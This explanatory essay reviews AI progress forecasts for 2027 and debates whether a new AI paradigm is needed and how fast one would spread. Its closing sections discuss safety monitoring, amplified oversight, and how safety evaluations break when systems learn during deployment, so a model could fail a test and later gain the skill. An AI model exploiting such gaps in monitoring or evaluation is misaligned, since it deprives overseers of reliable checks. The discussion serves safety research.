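Their methods give a range of dates for the AI researcher. Extending the trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that researchers report gives mid-2028. In the team's existing model, half of the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 reach the milestone by February 2027. That date moves later if the futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because growth is then slower than in most of the futures selected on the November figure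 alone.

This filter keeps a small part of the original model. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. Such an unlikely result may mean that progress is unusually fast, or that the model was wrong in ways that also make its later dates unreliable. The authors looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

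Their forecasts had also moved before. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such AI would need from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described their forecasts as only slightly shorter than before and acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would.

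### Forecasts that expected slower change

Some forecasters who expected slower progress have also had to raise their forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best model's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and extending the long-term trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Mythos Preview passed her 20th percentile in the spring, but it isn't possible to tell from METR's original tasks whether any model has passed her median.

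Greenblatt's expectations were too high for 2025 and too low for 2026. Before the summer of 2025, he found the case for very fast progress fairly convincing, with time horizons of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, almost two doublings short. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

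*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 because of the limit on compute for reinforcement learning, the same reason Epoch AI gave. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown by September 2026, though one could still come in 2027.

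### What 2027 has yet to decide

People who accept METR's findings still disagree about 2027. The AI Futures team thinks a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not that year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of rapid self-improvement says that METR's report "is missing too much" to support such conclusions.

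OpenAI's research tasks offer a way to tell these views apart. If the rough 50% time horizon of 2.2 hours keeps doubling every five months, it will be about 15 hours, or two working days, at the end of 2027. An agent that completes half of all tasks of that length would be extremely useful, but to replace its researchers, a company would need AI that can plan and finish projects lasting months. For a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, the time horizon would have to double much faster, or success on short tasks would have to matter more than it seems to now. Running thousands of agents at once might make short tasks matter more, provided that someone can tell which results are good.

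The other thing to watch is judgement, where people still lead. If models begin to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, the gains on checkable tasks will have spread to work that requires judgement. Otherwise, time horizons on benchmarks could keep doubling through 2027 while research still depends on human decisions.

Better disclosure would settle some of the remaining questions about compute and pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models changed over time and asked other companies to do the same. If several companies published these figures along with the training compute they used, outsiders could check Aschenbrenner's first two factors of 100 without relying on benchmarks. But a deliberate slowdown could leave all the forecasts for 2027 untested, because they assume that the companies will keep going as fast as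 they can.

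## Whether another break is needed, and how fast it would spread

The forecasts for 2027 mostly assume that AI able to do a person's intellectual work will grow out of today's language models. Some researchers think it can't, and someone must first invent a different design. Others think this dispute hardly affects the forecast dates, because a new design could arrive soon and spread fast. Past technologies rarely improved in large jumps, but they are limited evidence here because the best-known argument for a sudden change concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

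### The case for accumulated changes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's reasons for expecting the current paradigm to last. More compute, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, and all three can plausibly continue at their past rates until 2030. The paper relies on a 2024 study of four possible bottlenecks: power, chips, data and the minimum time that each training step takes. It found that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. A rival design would also lack a trained workforce at the start and would struggle to attract money while the current approach keeps working. The paper mentions one consideration on the other side, which is that investors have more reason to look for something cheaper as training runs become more expensive.

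However, their definition of the paradigm is very broad. It covers systems that use large amounts of computation and data for learning and search, including agents. Their examples of a real alternative are computer emulations of human brains and systems that hardly learn at all. LeCun would call his JEPA a new paradigm, but they probably would not. Their case therefore supports the claim that AI will keep relying on large-scale learning more strongly than the claim that language models will be enough.

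People most often name continual learning as the missing ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever consider it a major bottleneck, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good memory can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. Developers have mostly used this approach so far, so whether Douglas was right depends on whether it counts as a solution.

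### Reasons for expecting a different design

According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Yann LeCun expects the first human-level AI to use deep learning but not a language model, while Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun argues that an intelligent system has to predict how the world will change, including as a result of its own actions, and that learning to predict text doesn't teach it to do this. Marcus argues that neural networks need symbolic methods to follow rules exactly.

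Thane Ruthenis's reason, in *A Bear Case*, is that language models generalise poorly. A model may manage one task but fail at another so similar that any person who can do one can do the other. He concluded that models can solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, and close variations on those problems. A long project moves step by step away from anything in that data, so models would lose track of it. In March 2025, he guessed that the missing ideas were 5 to 15 years away.

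Some of his predictions have held up badly. He wrote that software agents broke down once a codebase became complex, and he expected the case for other views to collapse by the end of 2025. Instead, programmers adopted coding agents in large numbers that winter. He also said that his other predictions might fail if language models solved mathematics. The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis falls short of that, but it is closer than he expected models to get. His claim that reinforcement learning would generalise little beyond easily checked tasks has held up better, since METR's staff still found no use for the evaluations that models designed.

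Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the most detailed case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the genome is too small to contain a complicated design for the human brain, and that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that a fairly simple algorithm exists that can learn almost anything, though nobody knows how it works. Byrnes thinks language models lack this algorithm and get most of their power from imitating human text. His test of the difference is whether AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

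In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain what he thinks models are missing. Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training data, then puts several textbooks on the subject into its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A person builds these concepts over weeks as the connections in the brain change. A model's weights stay fixed, so it has to work through the whole subject again for every token it writes, within a limited number of layers.

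One reader replied that written notes remove this limit. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text, and build on it in later steps. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, which the model again has to understand from scratch. The reader also doubted that automating AI research requires learning on this scale, because the relevant mathematics and computer science are already in the training data. Nobody has run the experiment, though a developer could try a small version.

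Byrnes has since narrowed his claim. In early 2026 he told the podcast host Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that he should not have said language models would plateau. Chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming able to do everything else, and language models could improve in the same way. He now says only that language models will never gain some abilities, and he admitted that he would probably have underestimated them if forced to guess. The narrower claim fits the progress of 2026 but is harder to test.

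### How long until the next paradigm

Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models will never be enough. He then estimates how long the wait for something better would be, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years can be expected to last about T more.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two breaks. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If T years have passed and t remain, that share is T/(T + t). The wait is longer than t only if the share is smaller than this, so

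P(wait exceeds t) = T/(T + t)

The probability of no break is one half when t equals T, so the median wait is T. It is three quarters when t is a third of T, so there is a 25% chance that the break comes by then. Counting nine years from the transformer in 2017 gives a median wait of nine more years and a 25% chance of a break within three. Alexander also counts 16 years from 2010, his date for modern deep learning, which gives a 25% chance within about five years.

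| Last comparable break | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Deep learning, dated from AlexNet (2012) | 14 | 4.7 years | 14 years | 42 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
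| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

The estimated wait for the missing break depends heavily on which past break it resembles. The median is two years if a new training stage would be enough, and 59 years if AI has to abandon multi-layer networks. Moving the start of deep learning from 2010 to 2012 hardly changes the estimate.

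The rule is a way to make a guess when nothing else is known, and past breaks can't really test it, because its median is always right half the time when averaged over a whole gap. The median wait equals the time already elapsed, so the actual wait is longer than the median during the first half of any gap and shorter during the second. In 1976, nine years after Alexander's date for multi-layer networks, the rule would have given a 25% chance of a break within three years, but the next one on his list came 34 years later. In 2016 it would have given a median of six years, and the transformer arrived the following year. Applying the formula to one known T also requires assuming beforehand that a gap of 5 to 10 years is as likely as one of 50 to 100.

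It also predicts the next break of a given size, which may not be the one that leads to human-level AI. If only half of such breaks would lead there, the chance of one within three years drops from one in four to about one in eight. Alexander remarks that people who expect language models to suffice also think it will take about three to five years. He is comparing their typical estimate with the early end of his own range. His medians fall in 2035 and 2042, well after the dates in the forecasts for 2027.

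The calculation does refute the idea that needing a new paradigm makes human-level AI too distant to worry about. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion without the rule, guessing that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away. With T at 9, the rule gives a 38% chance that it arrives in that range, a 36% chance that it arrives sooner and a 26% chance that it arrives later.

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on the rule. He thinks companies will stay with language models as long as extra compute improves them. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try alternatives researchers have already proposed, and then progress will continue where it left off. On this view, a forecaster could extend the current trend even if language models eventually stop improving.

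This requires one of the existing proposals to work at large scale, and so far companies have tested few of them at that scale. The two arguments are also in tension, because if companies avoid new paradigms while language models keep improving, the next break may take longer than the rule suggests. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI's own contribution to research, will more than make up for any delay.

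### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measured AlexNet's lead in years of earlier progress, and did the same for many other technologies. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports a search through 37 trends that found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and another five that clearly added between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

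AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but this probably overstates how common jumps are, because it had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. According to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, it started with cases that people had suggested and kept the most promising. The post's author separately looked at 50 technologies and found 12 with big discontinuities. If a third of those held up on closer inspection, about 4 in 50 technologies would have a large and clear jump, and the author suspects that even this is too high. These figures cover a technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump in any particular three-year period is much lower.

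Shah and colleagues explain why jumps should be rare in a field with thousands of researchers. Such a field divides into many smaller problems. If all of them have to be solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress is instead the sum of many contributions, each counts for little. For example, tripling one of 100 equal contributions raises the total by only 2%.

They call the resulting assumption approximate continuity. It means that general capabilities won't jump as long as compute, data and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast over time if AI itself greatly increases the research effort. They also accept occasional jumps on single tasks. They searched for cases in which a larger model went from guessing to more than 90% correct and found only a few. The two they describe both involved about ten times as much compute or more.

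Neither kind of evidence rules out the break that Byrnes expects. Shah and colleagues say that a large enough paradigm shift could create a new set of problems with a different rate of progress, so their assumption of continuity depends on their assumption that the paradigm will last. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits, but replies that some simple ideas still come late, such as wheels on suitcases, and that the brain is proof that at least one important learning algorithm is undiscovered. The base rates are a good reason to expect the next improvement to be modest, but they can't be used to estimate how large an improvement a new learning algorithm would bring.

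### From a working prototype to the leading design

Byrnes and the METR researcher Thomas Kwa disagree most about what happens after someone finds a better design. Byrnes expects a method to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in zero to two years. He thinks this might take no more than 30 person-years of research, whereas he says AI 2027 assumes millions for the same step.

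He again bases this on the difference between imitation and learning from scratch. A language model quickly becomes useful by imitating people, but then has trouble getting far beyond them. A brain-like system would be useless for a long time because it would have to work out almost everything for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. But any method that can reach human level without copying people should be able to keep improving with little extra research.

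Byrnes also guesses that training such a system would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's estimated total is about 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten Nvidia H100 processors, at roughly 10^15 operations per second each, could perform that many in a little over three weeks at full speed. Byrnes bases his guess on what he thinks the brain computes, and the guess is the least certain part of his case.

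In the first reply under his post, a commenter argues that the change would be slower. Early versions of a new design will be worse than later ones, and developers can combine them with language models, so they would blend into existing trends. The core ideas of language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but making the models work this well took years. The commenter also expects developers to reach each level of ability first with huge amounts of compute, and only later with little. Someone with a large cluster would have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

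The reply estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to become far better at Go than any human as it needed to become a skilled player. It predicts slower gains for general AI near the level of the best people, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, matching AlphaZero's gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

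The speed depends on how efficient the first working version is. If Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 operations produce a system as capable as a skilled person, 40,000 times that is 8 × 10^26, not much more than the estimate for Grok 4. A company with a large data centre could complete that increase within months. If the first such system already needs 10^26 operations, companies would have to build most of the extra capacity. At the usual fourfold growth a year, a 40,000-fold increase would take seven to eight years without better algorithms.

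Kwa's scenario looks more like earlier changes in AI than Ruthenis's does. Kwa supposes that AGI arrives around 2033 and that one big innovation comes first. That innovation might be a design from a moderately different line of research that appears in 2027, overtakes transformers in 2029 and speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. He compares this with Ruthenis's prediction of disaster within a year of the discovery. For one year to matter as much as the eight before it, progress would have to become about eight times as fast. The change from LSTMs to transformers less than doubled the slope on the chart Kwa used.

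The ECI now rises by about 14 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra scores 41 points higher than GPT-4. Another 41 points would take between 18 months and two years at 1.5 to 2 times the current rate, and less than five months at eight times. Reasoning models, the largest recent change in training, came with roughly a doubling of the rate, which is at the upper end of Kwa's range.

The next change could be more abrupt than Kwa expects. Alexander points out that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that companies have now built the data centres. GPT-4 used nearly a million times as much compute as the original transformer. If a new design's advantage grew with scale as the transformer's did in Gundlach and colleagues' fits, a millionfold increase in compute would multiply its compute-equivalent gain by almost 50. The transformer's gain arrived over several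 years, but a company willing to take the risk could now get most of such a gain in one or two training runs. Users would see a level jump, even if researchers had seen it coming well in advance from small experiments.

Shah and colleagues argue, however, that a new paradigm would use existing infrastructure less efficiently, because companies built it for the current one. Engineers would also need time to write fast code for the new design and make it stable at large scale. It therefore seems possible that the new paradigm would replace the current one within a year or two of the first convincing results, which is faster than in Kwa's scenario. Byrnes's much faster change also requires the new algorithm to be extremely efficient from the start, and no past case in AI supports that assumption.

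### Consequences for forecasts and safety research

If language models are enough, or if Alexander is right that a replacement would continue their trend, forecasters can keep extending the current trend lines. In Kwa's scenario, those lines would be accurate until about 2029 and then too low. If Byrnes is right, forecasters can learn almost nothing from them about when superintelligence will arrive, because the method behind it would be an obscure research topic until shortly beforehand. Forecasters who take Kwa's scenario or Byrnes's view seriously should also follow small experiments with new designs, especially how quickly results improve with compute.

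Safety research depends on the answer even more. Shah and colleagues chose methods that developers can add to current systems at short notice. Amplified oversight uses AI to help people judge the work of AI that is better than they are. Monitoring uses automatic checks that use little compute to pick out the most suspicious outputs for closer review. If progress within the paradigm stalls, these methods become less relevant, but so do the dangers they address. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, Shah and colleagues say many of their plans will no longer be appropriate.

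Some of this work would probably carry over. Any system that learns from feedback needs someone to judge its actions, whatever network it uses. Tests before release are less likely to carry over if the new design keeps learning from its users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that an evaluation stays valid only until the model's next update. Byrnes adds that such a system might fail a test of a dangerous skill and then learn it a week later.

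The behaviour of current models may not carry over either. Liron told Byrnes that using Claude Code had made him slightly more optimistic, because it was so capable yet still stopped and waited for instructions. Byrnes replied that he expects more powerful AI to have a very different disposition, because it will come from a different paradigm. He thinks language models act much like the people whose text they imitate, and that a system that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning and planning would lack that influence. If he is also right about compute, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and rules that apply only to the largest data centres would not cover most of those groups.

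Shah and colleagues deliberately leave some risks until researchers know more about how the dangerous capabilities arise. Kwa's scenario allows time for this, because the new design trails transformers for about two years, during which people can study it. In Byrnes's scenario there may be no such period, and safety work would then have to start while the new design still looks like a curiosity.
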